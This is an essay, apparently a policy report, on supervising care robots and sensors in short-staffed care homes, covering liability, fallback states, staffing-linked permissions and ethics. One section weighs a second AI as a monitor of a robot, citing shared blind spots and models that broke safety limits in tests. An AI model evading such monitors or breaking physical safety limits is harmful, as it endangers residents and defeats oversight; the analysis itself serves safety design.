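The home's best defence is a 2005 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A health insurer had sued a care home after a resident fell in her room and broke a thighbone. The court rejected the claim, holding that a home must take only customary measures that are possible with reasonable money and staff. The home could cite this ruling to argue that its duties did not include providing a second night nurse, especially if it had advertised the post and found nobody.

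That defence is weaker when the home has chosen to monitor a known risk. The logs that Article 26 requires it to keep would show how long earlier alerts went unanswered. If they showed ten-minute delays week after week, the home could hardly claim it didn't know one nurse was too few.

The AI Act places the duty of oversight on the organisation, not on the nurse who carries it out. German law does hold her responsible for how she does her work, but missing an alarm while holding a man who would otherwise fall is hardly negligent, whereas muting the phone to finish paperwork would be. Labour law also limits what employees must pay for ordinary mistakes. A written warning to her employer that she couldn't cover all the alarms would strengthen her position.

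The worker's qualification also matters. According to the ministry's guide, a trained helper may measure a resident's blood sugar, but only a nurse may judge the result and decide what to do. A home that left a helper alone to interpret breathing alarms would be much harder to defend.

So quite possibly nobody in this case has broken the AI Act. If the machine were a bed-exit sensor with no medical purpose, Article 26 wouldn't apply, and the family would have to rely on staffing law and claims for damages.

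### Who should set the number?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people near an automated system can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, control over her own actions and the right intentions. The nurse in room 4 had an alert and good intentions, but for eleven minutes she had no power to intervene, and her training couldn't change that.

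In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) concludes that people often can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look acceptable. He would require an agency to show evidence that oversight works before it adopts the system. He writes about government decisions, but a care home could meet a similar requirement with a record of response times from a trial at normal staffing.

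Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies supply the service. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) notes that a care robot, its AI model, the cloud service and the care platform may all come from different providers. Marciniak, who works at a physics institute, wants the institution using the system to be responsible for the whole service. This would be simpler for families, but a small care home would need contracts that let it recover money from a supplier whose software fails.

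In Social Europe's *Robots in social care*, Samantha Howe of the European Federation of Public Service Unions and the researcher Karol Florek argue that robots in Japan shifted staff from caring for people to supervising machines. They accept that sensors can detect emergencies but insist on human oversight. They also cite a survey of 3,800 Finnish care workers, who were most willing to accept robots for tasks that don't involve direct care and least willing for tasks that involve touch.

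Care providers tend to want fewer fixed staffing requirements. In Germany, the private providers' association bpa has long pushed for more flexible rules on the share of qualified nurses, because a home that can't fill its posts may have to leave beds empty. The same objection would apply to a fixed number of overseers. A response-time limit would give homes more freedom, since they could meet it by adding a carer, reducing false alarms or having a neighbour on call, but inspectors would need access to reliable logs to check compliance.

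Countries and unions can seek such limits without waiting for the EU. The amended Act, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), lets member states keep or introduce rules on AI at work that are more favourable to workers, and allows collective agreements to do the same. A union could use this provision to negotiate a maximum number of monitored residents for each night carer.

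## What can a machine safely do when nobody can come at once?

Neither Japan's staffing rules nor the EU's AI Act lists the tasks that a care machine may do while the only carer is busy. A home can judge each task by comparing two times. The *safe waiting time* is how long a resident can wait without serious harm after the machine stops or makes a mistake. The *response time* is how long a person takes to reach the resident. If the response time on a bad night is longer than the safe waiting time, the task needs a carer in the room or a machine with a better fallback state.

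### Two times and three conditions

An average response time doesn't show how often residents wait long enough to be harmed. In the earlier example, where one carer gets nine alerts an hour from thirty residents, the simple queue formula gives an average wait of six minutes, but one in twenty waits is longer than 25 minutes and one in a hundred is longer than 41. When two carers share sixty residents, one in twenty waits is longer than 11 minutes. If the safe waiting time for a task is 15 minutes, the home with two carers might reasonably let a machine do it alone, but the home with one carer should not.

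Silent failures can make the response time much longer. If a machine stops without an alert just after a carer's round and the next round is in two hours, the response time is two hours, even if the carer is in the corridor.

A better fallback state lets a resident wait safely for longer without the home hiring more staff. A resident hanging in a sling can wait only a few minutes, but if the lift can lower her back onto the mattress without power, she can wait for hours.

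Some harm is complete before anyone could arrive, so a machine that works alone should also meet three conditions:

- The harm is reversible. A carer can pick up a dropped towel but can't take back a tablet that a resident has swallowed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes a similar limit, under which machines act alone only when their actions are reversible and the possible consequences are small.
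- The failure triggers an alert. Otherwise nobody sets out to help.
- The resident can refuse or stop the machine. An (2025), in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, reports that older people want to be able to disable features such as exercise reminders and to switch the whole system off. Some residents can't use a button, so the machine also has to treat pulling away or crying out as a refusal.

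A resident's right to stop the machine can create a danger, for example if she presses the stop button while a lift is holding her in the air. The button therefore has to make the lift lower her safely, not just cut the power.

### Why stopping is often unsafe

A factory machine is usually harmless once it stops, but a care machine that stops while supporting a resident can put her in danger. If it stops while lifting her out of bed, she hangs in a sling that presses on her thighs, and she may panic and struggle. A frail resident can slip under the water if it stops while bathing her. Draining the bath prevents this but leaves her wet and cold.

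A feeding robot can usually stop safely by withdrawing the spoon. But a resident who has had insulin for the meal may develop dangerously low blood sugar if she doesn't finish eating, and stopping doesn't help someone who is already choking.

*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) examined a robot that helps patients stand up and walk. If its battery runs out halfway through, the patient can lose her balance, although she will most likely fall back onto the seat. The paper recommends calculating the worst-case power use beforehand, so the robot doesn't start a movement it can't finish. The robot should also send a regular signal to the staff's control panel, which raises an alarm if the signal stops.

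*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, describes three kinds of stop that engineers distinguish. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop keeps the power on after the halt. Cutting the power can release a load, so a category 0 stop is safe for a lift only if a brake or a self-locking screw holds the resident. A category 2 stop can hold her with the motors, but only while the battery lasts.

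Stopping safely is harder for a humanoid robot, because it has to keep balancing after it stops, which takes working software, sensors and motors. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) treats a failure to balance as a separate hazard, because a conventional machine needs no energy or computation to stay in its safe state. One remedy it describes is software that predicts whether the robot can still reach a balanced stop, and starts the fallback while that is still possible.

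In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) warn that withdrawing a robot's permission to act while it is transferring a patient can cause the harm that the safeguard should prevent. They propose that the robot slow down, finish moving to a safe intermediate position, such as one where the patient is supported again, and ask a qualified person to take over. If nobody does so within a set time, it makes a controlled stop. In a short-staffed home that last step may happen often, so the resident must be able to stay in the intermediate position for a long time.

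### What happened when self-driving cars stopped

Self-driving cars have a similar fallback, which engineers call the *minimal risk condition*. When a car can't continue, it puts itself into a safer state, such as standing on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), German road law requires the car to attempt to reach this state when it reaches a system limit, when a fault impairs its driving, or when it reaches the edge of the conditions it was designed for.

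Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that the name refers only to the least risky condition available, which may still be unacceptable, as when a car stops in a motorway lane. A remote operator may then have to choose between leaving the car there and moving it, both of which are dangerous. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car shouldn't drive where its fallback would be unacceptable, even if it can drive well there.

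*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of robotaxi stops that caused trouble. A driverless car in Austin obstructed an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting. In San Francisco, about ten robotaxis blocked narrow streets by stopping at the same time. In another case, a car's response to danger worsened the injuries of a pedestrian trapped underneath it. These reports don't show how often stopping prevented a crash, so they aren't evidence that the cars should have kept driving.

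Applied to a care home, Kröger and Brettin's suggestion means that a robot shouldn't begin a lift if no carer could reach a half-lifted resident in time. The rule needs to be stricter in care than on the road because a resident can't get down from a sling the way most passengers can get out of a stopped car.

Even a safe stop takes up staff time. Kröger and Brettin cite an international standard that always requires a person to be involved before a stopped car resumes driving. In care, somebody has to check both the robot and the resident, who may have moved, fallen asleep or changed her mind.

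### Five machines and a thirty-minute wait

Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省) expects call-in staff at homes with the lighter staffing ratio to arrive within about thirty minutes. The table compares those thirty minutes with the safe waiting time for each of five machines, assuming the carer on shift can't leave another resident. The waiting times are rough judgements, not clinical limits.

| Machine and problem | Safe waiting time | Best fallback state | Is thirty minutes soon enough? |
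|---|---|---|---|
| Bed-exit sensor fails and a resident falls | Perhaps an hour if she is uninjured; minutes if she is bleeding badly | Alarm when the sensor stops working, with rounds as a backup | Often, but only if somebody knows she has fallen |
| Delivery robot gets stuck | Hours for towels | Parked by a wall, clear of escape routes | Yes, for ordinary loads |
| Medicine dispenser fails | Hours for many tablets; much less for some | Locked, with an alert | For most late doses; not for a wrong dose |
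| Resident tells a companion about chest pain or suicidal thoughts | Minutes for chest pain; anything from minutes to days for suicidal thoughts | Live call to a person, plus an alert to the carer | No |
| Lifting robot stops halfway | Minutes | Resident back on a bed or chair, without relying on the failed part | No |

Whether a bed-exit sensor is safe to rely on depends mostly on whether carers still make their rounds. Without rounds, if the sensor fails, a resident who falls may lie on the floor until morning, and doctors commonly treat more than an hour there as a danger in itself. A regular signal from the sensor would reveal a flat battery or a loose cable within minutes, while the daily check that Japan requires can leave a fault undiscovered for almost 24 hours. Staff also need to test the sensor by getting on and off the bed, because the signal or a status screen may not show that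 someone has put it back under the wrong part of the mattress.

The delivery robot is the easiest case. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, set out a five-step fallback that suits it well, in which the robot secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. But it can't withdraw if its wheels have locked. *Physical AI* recommends choosing fallbacks that don't rely on the part that has failed, which here could mean a brake release that lets a carer push the robot aside. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, add that evacuation rules limit where large robots may wait. A robot carrying towels can wait all night in an alcove as long as it isn't blocking a fire door.

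A safe fallback is harder to choose for a medicine dispenser, because locking it prevents a double dose but can also withhold a dose the resident needs. Many tablets can wait a few hours, but some people with Parkinson's disease become stiff and unable to move if a dose is much more than half an hour late. A dispenser that locks and alerts a carer is therefore reasonable for routine tablets, but emergency medicines such as an angina spray should be kept outside it. A second person should check the filling, because a wrongly filled dispenser will give out the wrong tablets on time every day without raising an alert. An empty tray also doesn't show that the resident swallowed the tablets.

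The dispenser shouldn't decide doses that depend on the resident's condition. Eide and Holt give the example of a resident who asks a robot for her insulin. They want the robot to refuse without distressing her, call a nurse and record the request.

A conversational companion can safely talk about football or old films with nobody nearby, but it needs human help when a resident mentions chest pain. It might reply kindly and carry on, leaving both the resident and the carer unaware that no help is coming. Call-in staff would arrive too late for a heart attack, so the companion needs to connect her to the emergency service at once and alert the carer on shift. It shouldn't try to decide whether the pain is only indigestion. Some ambulance trips will be unnecessary, and a home that finds this unacceptable needs a nurse who is always available by phone.

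Suicidal thoughts need a more graded response. A resident who says she is tired of living may want company, while one who has saved up tablets needs somebody with her immediately. The companion can keep talking to her and connect her to a crisis line or an on-call nurse, but it can't take the tablets away. She may also ask it not to tell anyone. Before she first uses it, the home should explain what it will pass on, because if it promises secrecy and then breaks that promise, she could stop confiding in anyone.

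A robot that lifts people fails the test unless a carer is in the room. Eide and Holt would allow physical help only under live supervision, and *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposal from the same company, requires a qualified carer to be present throughout every transfer to a wheelchair. The robot would also have to get consent before starting and at each stage, and stop if the answer was unclear. One of the tests in *CRAB-H* uses at least thirty acted scenes of distress. The proposal acknowledges that a robot that passes all thirty might still miss about one distress signal in ten, which is another reason to keep a carer there.

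Machines that move residents differ in how much danger they leave a resident in when they stop. If a mattress that slowly tilts to relieve pressure on a resident's skin stops, she is still lying in bed and can usually wait an hour or two for a carer to turn her by hand. The mattress could still trap an arm or pull on a tube, so the home would have to assess each resident. But the two-times test takes account of the danger when a machine stops, so it works better here than a blanket rule against unsupervised physical help.

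### Fixed skills and asking for help

Researchers have proposed several designs that would reduce the need for a carer to come quickly. Qiu and colleagues expect that care robots will soon choose from a limited set of permitted skills and defer to a person when they are unsure. A robot might be able to fetch a cup, open a curtain or call a nurse, and do nothing else. This makes testing much easier because the maker can examine each skill and its fallback in advance.

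The robot's safety limits should be enforced outside the language model. Eide and Holt cite tests by Google DeepMind in which leading AI models of 2025 broke safety limits specific to a robot's body at least 30% of the time. Today's models are much stronger, but a separate controller will still cap the robot's force if the model misunderstands an instruction.

A robot that defers to a person when it is uncertain needs a way to measure that uncertainty. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a system that calculates how uncertain a robot's AI model is about its next action and asks a person for a correction when the uncertainty is high. The benefit depends on where the designer sets the threshold and whether the confidence scores are accurate. If a robot is wrong in a tenth of the cases it scores as 99% certain, it will make those mistakes without asking for help.

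A cautious robot can also ask for help too often. Qiu and colleagues report that in one trial of a humanoid robot talking with older adults, 47% of logged requests got a fallback reply because the system wasn't confident it had understood them. If thirty residents each made four requests a night, and a carer spent four minutes on every request the robot couldn't interpret, that rate would mean more than three and a half hours of work a night. Newer language models would probably need far less help, but a home should find out how much before it relies on a robot to refer unclear requests to carers.

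A robot that asks a person to take over may get no answer. According to *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), a robot must stay in a safe state if a person doesn't take control, and alert the operator that it is no longer working normally. Deferring to a person therefore works only for tasks that the robot can safely leave undone.

### Permissions that shrink with the staff on duty

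Eide and Holt would give each robot a separate permission for every task and site. A robot allowed to deliver meals in one home would need new evidence before doing so elsewhere, and good results in a care home wouldn't count as evidence for a private house. If the robot's record fell below the required standard, its permission would automatically drop by a level.

*ARC-2* bases a robot's permissions on its performance, not on how many carers are at work. But it also requires each permission to state how quickly a qualified person has to take over and what happens if nobody can. A home could go further and link each permission to the staff who are free at that moment.

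Suppose two carers are on duty in the sixty-resident home. The lifting robot may start a transfer while one carer stands beside it and the other is free. The system must never withdraw permission halfway through a lift, so if the second carer is called to an emergency, the robot finishes the transfer but may not begin another. When both carers are busy, only machines that can wait safely, such as the delivery robot, may start new tasks.

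The system should count only the carers who are free. This is in line with *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which considers whether an intervention is workable in the situation at hand. To confirm that a carer is free, the lifting robot could require one to press a button at the bedside before each lift. For machines that don't need someone in the room, the system would have to estimate who is free from open alerts and the jobs carers have logged.

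No trial has tested staffing-dependent permissions in a care home, and Eide and Holt's scheme is an untested proposal from a company that develops tools for governing robots. Its main weakness is that the machine would stop helping on the nights when carers need it most. A carer alone on the floor might lift a resident by hand and injure them both, or tell the system that a colleague was present. The home has to plan what carers will do when the machine won't operate, which may mean leaving the resident safely in bed until someone else arrives.

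### Limits on alerts

A home could also cap the number of alerts each overseer receives per hour. If an overseer can handle six an hour and a seventh arrives, the system might send it to a remote nurse or a neighbouring unit. The queue formula supports this, because a given percentage cut in alerts shortens waits by a larger percentage, but there is little direct evidence that caps work in care homes.

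When nobody else can take a human carer's alerts, it is safer to cap the work that machines create than the number of alerts they deliver. Capping alerts is dangerous because a resident whose alert comes after the cap is reached needs help just as much as those who came before. When the carer is close to her limit, the delivery robot can postpone its rounds and the companion can save its non-urgent questions until morning, while fall alerts still get through. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) similarly suggests reducing the speed or scope of autonomous systems' decisions to what people can supervise.

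### A second sensor or a second AI

A second sensor can detect falls that the first one misses. Suppose two sensors each miss 5% of falls. If their errors are unrelated, together they will miss only one fall in 400. But if both use the home's wireless network, and 2% of falls happen while it is down, together they will miss about one fall in 48, more than eight times as many.

Kröger and Brettin take an example from the nuclear industry, where adding more copies of the same safety system doesn't make the risk of failure very low, because one fault can disable them all. Engineers there therefore use different designs, such as emergency diesel generators of different types. In a care home, a pressure sensor under the mattress could work alongside a radar on the ceiling, with separate power supplies and different ways of sending alerts.

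Adding a second sensor nearly doubles the number of false alarms if either sensor can alert the carer. If both must detect a fall before an alert is sent, false alarms become rare, but the system misses nearly twice as many falls. The better choice depends on the resident. The extra trips may be justified for someone who falls often and breaks bones easily.

Extra sensors help less when the parts work but act at the wrong moment. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. Many of the hazards came from poor timing, premature actions and misreading the system's state rather than from broken components. Two sensors could both detect that a resident is sitting upright, and the robot could still start to lift her before she is ready.

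A second AI could, in principle, catch some of these errors. It would compare the robot's planned action with the camera image, the resident's words and the care plan, then block the action or call a person if the action didn't fit them. It would take up no staff time until it raised an alert, and it could check every action without getting tired.

However, two AIs may share blind spots. If both learned mainly from recordings of younger people, both may misunderstand a resident whose speech is slurred after a stroke. If both use the same camera, neither can see when a blanket covers the lens. Buying the second AI from another company helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated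 errors even when they came from different companies.

The monitor can also cause accidents. Eide and Holt call it a single point of failure, since false signals could force a dangerous stop or hide a robot's decline. A monitor should be able to prevent a lift from starting, but once the resident is in the air it should only be able to trigger the safe descent. It also shouldn't be able to cancel another device's alarm, because its mistakes would then leave a resident with no protection. An AI monitor is worth adding with these limits, but there is no good evidence yet that it can replace a carer's presence during a risky task.

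### How often do care robots need help?

Few makers or researchers publish how often a person has to step in. Eide and Holt report that the company Diligent Robotics has counted more than 1.25 million hospital deliveries by its robot Moxi, but a count of deliveries can't be used to predict how many rescues a home would need.

The best published result is in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), where a feeding robot used by eight people with motor impairments succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. The only failure was harmless and happened when someone accidentally clicked the stop button. If each attempt was one mouthful, a meal of thirty mouthfuls would still have about a one in four chance of an interruption at that rate.

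A newer American feeding robot needed much more help outside the laboratory. Six people with severe motor impairments each ate one meal with it, in offices, a conference room and a cafeteria. In about five hours of eating, researchers stepped in 24 times, for example to move a plate or restart the software. The users solved almost twice as many problems themselves through an app. The app reduces the need for helpers when users can manage the controls, but many residents with dementia couldn't use it.

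Robots that only talk can need help too. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) tested two robots that led exercises for people with dementia. One completed every interaction without a technical interruption or help from researchers, and the other completed 84.8% that way. Sessions averaged about 18 minutes. If an interaction means a whole session, the second robot had trouble about once every two hours of use, so the choice of robot greatly affected how much work was involved.

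Eide and Holt propose a much stricter standard for robots that work near residents without touching them. Before receiving permission, such a robot must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. A 400-hour trial is too short to show that a robot meets this limit. Even a robot that needed no help during the trial could plausibly have a true rate three times the limit. It would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention to be reasonably sure that the robot met the standard.

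Robots that met the standard would be fairly manageable. Ten of them working ten-hour nights would together need help about once every four nights. If one response in twenty came too late, there would be a late response about once every eighty nights. Late responses could be more frequent in practice, because a power cut can stop several robots and keep the carers busy at the same time.

The definition of an intervention also matters. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* measures the share of time steps in which a robot has stopped or asked for help, so one hour-long stop counts the same as sixty one-minute stops. The long stop is worse for a resident waiting in a sling, while the short ones are worse for a carer who has to keep leaving other residents. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend reporting false alarms per day, recovery time after faults and staff workload. Makers should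 also report how long a resident could safely have waited each time the robot stopped or asked for help, because a home needs that figure to apply the two-times test.

### Too many approvals or too many hidden failures

Giving machines less autonomy makes their work easier to control but takes more of the carer's attention. If a robot does 200 small tasks a night and a carer takes thirty seconds to approve each one, she spends 100 minutes of a ten-hour shift on approvals. By the hundredth request, she may be approving them without looking.

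If the robot acts alone instead, she saves the 100 minutes but may never hear about its mistakes. Asking a night carer to monitor the robot between other jobs is a weak safeguard, because busy people often miss the failures of a machine that is usually reliable.

Spot checks are a partial solution. If the robot makes two hidden mistakes a night and somebody reviews a random 5% of its tasks, the reviewer will find about one mistake every ten nights. That rate is enough to reveal a recurring fault within a few weeks, but it is far too slow to help a resident affected that night. Spot checks suit tasks such as handling towels and tidying, where a hidden mistake does little damage.

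A short-staffed home should therefore keep close human control over brief, risky tasks such as lifting, where a carer has to be in the room anyway and pressing one more button adds almost no work. It can give machines much more freedom in long, low-risk tasks whose failures are obvious or harmless. The hardest tasks are ones where an unnoticed failure could be fatal but constant supervision is impossible, such as watching a resident's breathing all night. A machine can add to carers' checks on the resident, but the home shouldn't use it as a reason to stop them.

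## Is thinly supervised machine care better than no care?

Few short-staffed homes could promise a quick response every night. Their managers can argue that a machine with too little supervision is still better than leaving calls unanswered. *Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) retells a case from a British parliamentary report in which a woman visiting her husband in hospital found him almost in tears because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. A nurse told her not to worry, since staff would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that he could call to take him to the toilet might have spared him this.

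### The case for using the machine

The argument has four steps:

1. Residents have needs that staff leave unmet.
2. The home can't find anyone to meet them.
3. The machine would do more good than harm, even with little supervision.
4. Using it won't leave residents with less human help than they would otherwise have had.

In *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?*, Prescott (2013) argues for care robots, citing neglect and abuse by human carers, many of them badly paid and poorly trained, and the falling number of workers for each older person. He concludes that the harm from failing to develop the robots might outweigh the risks of using them. Sparrow (2015), a critic of care robots, grants for the sake of argument in *Robots in aged care* that residents might be happier with robots than with stressed and sometimes rude staff.

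But Prescott defends robots that work alongside carers, and he thinks unsupervised ones are unlikely except in the very long term. Defending the use of robots in a home with one carer for sixty residents requires an argument that goes further than his.

Suppose a resident falls during a ten-hour night and can't call for help. A sensor detects 68% of falls, as the updated ceiling camera did in the Japanese study, and the carer arrives ten minutes after an alert. If the sensor misses the fall, the resident waits for the next round, or until morning if there are no rounds.

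| Night cover | Average time on the floor |
|---|---|
| No sensor and no rounds | 5 hours |
| Sensor, no rounds | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Rounds every two hours, no sensor | 1 hour |
| Sensor and rounds every two hours | 26 minutes |

The sensor is far better than nothing but worse than the rounds that a home might drop after buying it. A manager who has stopped the rounds can truthfully say that residents are much safer with the sensor than without it, although the rounds kept them safer still.

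### When a machine is worse than nothing

Sparrow and Sparrow remark in *In the hands of machines?* (2006) that a robot that broke down while lifting or bathing someone would be worse than no help. A resident whom nobody lifts is uncomfortable in bed, but one whose robot fails during a lift could be left hanging in a sling. So the third step of the argument holds for sensors and towel deliveries, but fails for any task where stopping halfway is more dangerous than never starting.

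Older people with "no care" also usually have some human contact, since a daughter may visit or a neighbour may look in. Sharkey and Sharkey worry that a robot could ease a family's guilt about leaving an older person alone, because the person has the robot to talk to. If a daughter then visits once a fortnight instead of once a week, the robot has to make up for the lost visits before it leaves her parent better off.

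Companion robots show that "better than nothing" can be a low standard. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a 2008 study in which visits from a robot dog reduced loneliness among care-home residents about as much as visits from a real dog, compared with a control group that got no visits. They point out that someone in solitary confinement might benefit from a robot too, but would benefit far more from friendly company. Howe and Florek, writing in Social Europe, cite three clinical studies that found no difference between the robot seal Paro and a comparable soft toy or a switched-off Paro. If that is right, a home that can't afford anything better could buy a soft toy instead of a robot.

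### Does accepting the comparison make the shortage permanent?

Sparrow and Sparrow distinguish two ways of using the labour that robots save. A home can keep its staff and give better care, which they find hard to object to, or it can care for the same residents with fewer staff. They expect homes to cut staff, whatever the designers intend, because staff account for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes. Sparrow adds that people who promote robots as the answer to a shortage of carers already assume that robots will replace carers, since they wouldn't solve the shortage otherwise.

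Prescott calls this a slippery-slope argument and asks how likely each step is. If every falling tree has a 90% chance of knocking down the next one, the expected damage is only ten trees, not a flattened forest. For older people to end up isolated, he argues, four things would have to happen:

- Robots would have to work without supervision.
- Homes would have to fail to use their remaining carers better.
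- Older people would have to do nothing to replace the contact they lost.
- Governments and care providers would have to treat human contact as unimportant.

If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be only 24%.

The conditions probably aren't independent, since a tight budget makes several of them more likely at once. Prescott's first condition also turns out to be unnecessary, because a government can count a machine as part of a worker before robots are autonomous. Japan has let homes reduce night staff because they use sensors, even though a person still has to answer every alert.

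So far, though, the staffing figures don't support the Sparrows' prediction. Japanese homes with robots have tended to employ more people, and few services with sensors have cut their night staff. But staffing supplements may have kept those numbers up, and the finance minister's advisers want to lower the supplements. That would be a much harder test of the prediction.

Carers could also leave if answering alerts replaces time with residents. Voinea and Wangmo (2025), in *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work*, argue that care work is meaningful when it lets people use their skills and judgment, develop virtues such as empathy, serve a purpose and fit the work into the rest of their lives. They cite research linking meaningful work to higher job satisfaction and better care. Answering alarms all night offers less of this meaning than spending an hour with one resident. But managers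 of Japanese care homes with robots reported less trouble keeping staff, so robots may also remove some of the reasons people leave.

A government could limit the danger by making any permission to run with fewer carers expire after a few years. To renew it, a home would have to show that it had advertised the missing posts at a competitive wage. Without an expiry date, nobody has much reason to check whether the shortage still exists.

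### Could better pay or immigration supply the carers?

Sparrow warns that if rich countries invest in robots instead of higher wages or new ways of organising care, older people may have to choose between a robot and no care. Their choice of the robot would be weak evidence that the policy was right. Howe and Florek trace the shortage to the low value that societies put on care work. Emmer De Albuquerque Green, in *How concerned should we be about 'carebots'?*, doesn't oppose the technology, but she warns that people could lose access to compassionate human support if governments don't also invest in it.

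The second step of the argument, that the home can't find anyone, therefore depends partly on wages, and whether it is true varies by country. In Japan, care jobs are much harder to fill than other jobs, which suggests that people avoid them and that better pay would attract some workers. But Japan has more vacancies than applicants overall, so other employers would lose the workers that care homes gained.

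Germany has a real shortage of nurses, but the claim of a shortage is much weaker for untrained staff, because far more people are looking for work as care helpers than there are vacancies. Some of them won't want night shifts, but if a German home has nobody to sit with a frightened resident, the reason is probably that it can't afford a helper, not that it can't find one.

Immigration could fill care jobs sooner than training could. Sparrow and Sparrow expected cheap immigrant labour to compete with robots. However, Prescott lists the use of migrant labour, along with poor pay and training, among the reasons many older people get poor care. Recruiting abroad can also move the shortage to the countries the carers leave.

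None of this helps a resident who has fallen tonight and is still on the floor. A home can install a sensor this month and campaign for higher fees next year, and the two conflict only if paying for one takes money from the other.

### Risks that residents did not choose

The resident who lies undiscovered didn't set the staffing level or choose the sensor. Sparrow notes that the two sides are unequal, with wealthy companies, officials and university engineers on one and isolated older people on the other. Sparrow and Sparrow propose that older people deliberate together about whether they want such robots. They would treat the result as a test of whether using the robots is ethical.

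Supporters of machine care can fairly reply that understaffing imposes risks too. Residents don't consent to a night with one carer and no sensor, or to losing their place when a group home closes a unit. So the fact that residents didn't choose the risks of thinly supervised machine care isn't enough to show that it's worse than no care.

It matters more who benefits. When a home adds a sensor and keeps its carers, the resident bears the risk of false reassurance but also gets faster help. If the home removes a carer, the resident bears the extra risk while the home, the insurer or the taxpayer keeps the saving. Care workers can lose too. Those in Emmer De Albuquerque Green's Oxford project feared lower pay, heavier workloads, unpaid training and having to use their own phones for AI systems.

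### Is human contact part of care?

Many frail people have little human contact except with those who wash them, feed them or clean their rooms. Sparrow and Sparrow therefore object even to robot cleaners. A human cleaner talks to the resident and asks where she wants her things, which gives her a small say over her surroundings. Sharkey and Sharkey cite studies linking loneliness to dementia, including one that followed 823 older people in Chicago for about five years. These studies can't rule out that early dementia makes people withdraw, but isolation is almost certainly bad for most people.

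Sparrow's deeper argument is that machine care would leave out part of a good life even if it kept people healthy and happy. Strapping people to their beds and keeping them blissful on morphine would be a terrible way to care for them, so a good life must include more than feeling good. He thinks it includes *recognition*, meaning that others value us as particular people, and *respect*, meaning that our aims count as much as theirs, both of which a machine can imitate but not provide.

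Yuan and colleagues reach a related conclusion using the work of the political theorist Joan Tronto, who holds that good care requires attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Responsiveness means finding out how the person has received the care and what she needs next. In their review, humanoid robots were less attentive than human carers. A thinly supervised robot may complete a task competently without anyone finding out how the resident responded.

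Prescott proposes separating human contact from physical work. Robots could do the chores, and carers could spend the time saved with the people who would gain most from company. He suggests that people with advanced dementia, who now receive many hours of care, may not be the ones who benefit most. Sparrow disagrees, arguing that human relationships make the life of someone with severe dementia better even if she is unaware of them, so more data on mood or sleep wouldn't settle the disagreement.

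The philosopher Coeckelbergh thinks visions of care homes run by robots are misleading, partly because they portray future residents as unfamiliar with technology. People who have spent their lives online may want to stay connected through machines, and may see being cut off from them as neglect. He still agrees that good care includes human carers.

How much human contact people lose when a machine replaces a carer depends heavily on the task and the hour. A carer who opens a sleeping woman's door at 3 a.m. gives her little company and may wake her. If a machine replaced the person who helps her dress, she would lose perhaps the longest conversation of her day. Sparrow and the Sharkeys both accept that some people would rather have a machine than a stranger help them in the toilet or the bath.

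### Consent when no carer is on offer

A resident with dementia may agree to a monitoring robot in the morning and forget by lunch that she agreed. Relatives could consent for her, but Sharkey and Sharkey ask whether a family should be able to sign away her privacy. In a separate chapter on robot carers (2012), they argue that a carer's duty to keep people safe doesn't justify every available means.

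*Granny and the robots* describes a more careful approach, in which engineers adapted a flat for one man with dementia after recording his habits and consulting his daughter and care workers. The system turned off taps and the cooker if he left them on, but he could override it. If he approached the front door at night, he heard his daughter's recorded voice encouraging him to go back to bed. If he went out anyway, the system alerted staff in the building. His sleep and continence improved, but this is a single case, and it depended on human oversight.

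Refusal is harder still, because a resident who turns the robot away when no carer is coming has in effect chosen to stay wet or hungry. Having only one acceptable option doesn't by itself make consent worthless, since patients validly consent to the only operation that can save them. But a home that cuts a night post and then offers the resident a robot or a long wait differs from the surgeon, because the home itself removed the other option.

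Residents can only meaningfully refuse machine care if the home sends a person afterwards, even if that person arrives late. The home should also count each refusal as a need for staff. Otherwise its figures will leave out residents who dislike the machine, and it will seem to need fewer carers than it does.

### What residents, families and care workers want

In Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, 23 people connected with one nursing home discussed a robot that would remind residents about therapy and walk them there. The participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The researchers identified 22 values, and participants mentioned competence most often.

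Everyone agreed that the robot must in the end accept a resident's refusal to go to therapy. All the groups except the residents wanted it to try to persuade her first. One therapist explained that staff always try at least twice but have to sense when persuasion is hopeless, and doubted that a robot could. Two of the relatives wanted the robot to show some authority while staying polite.

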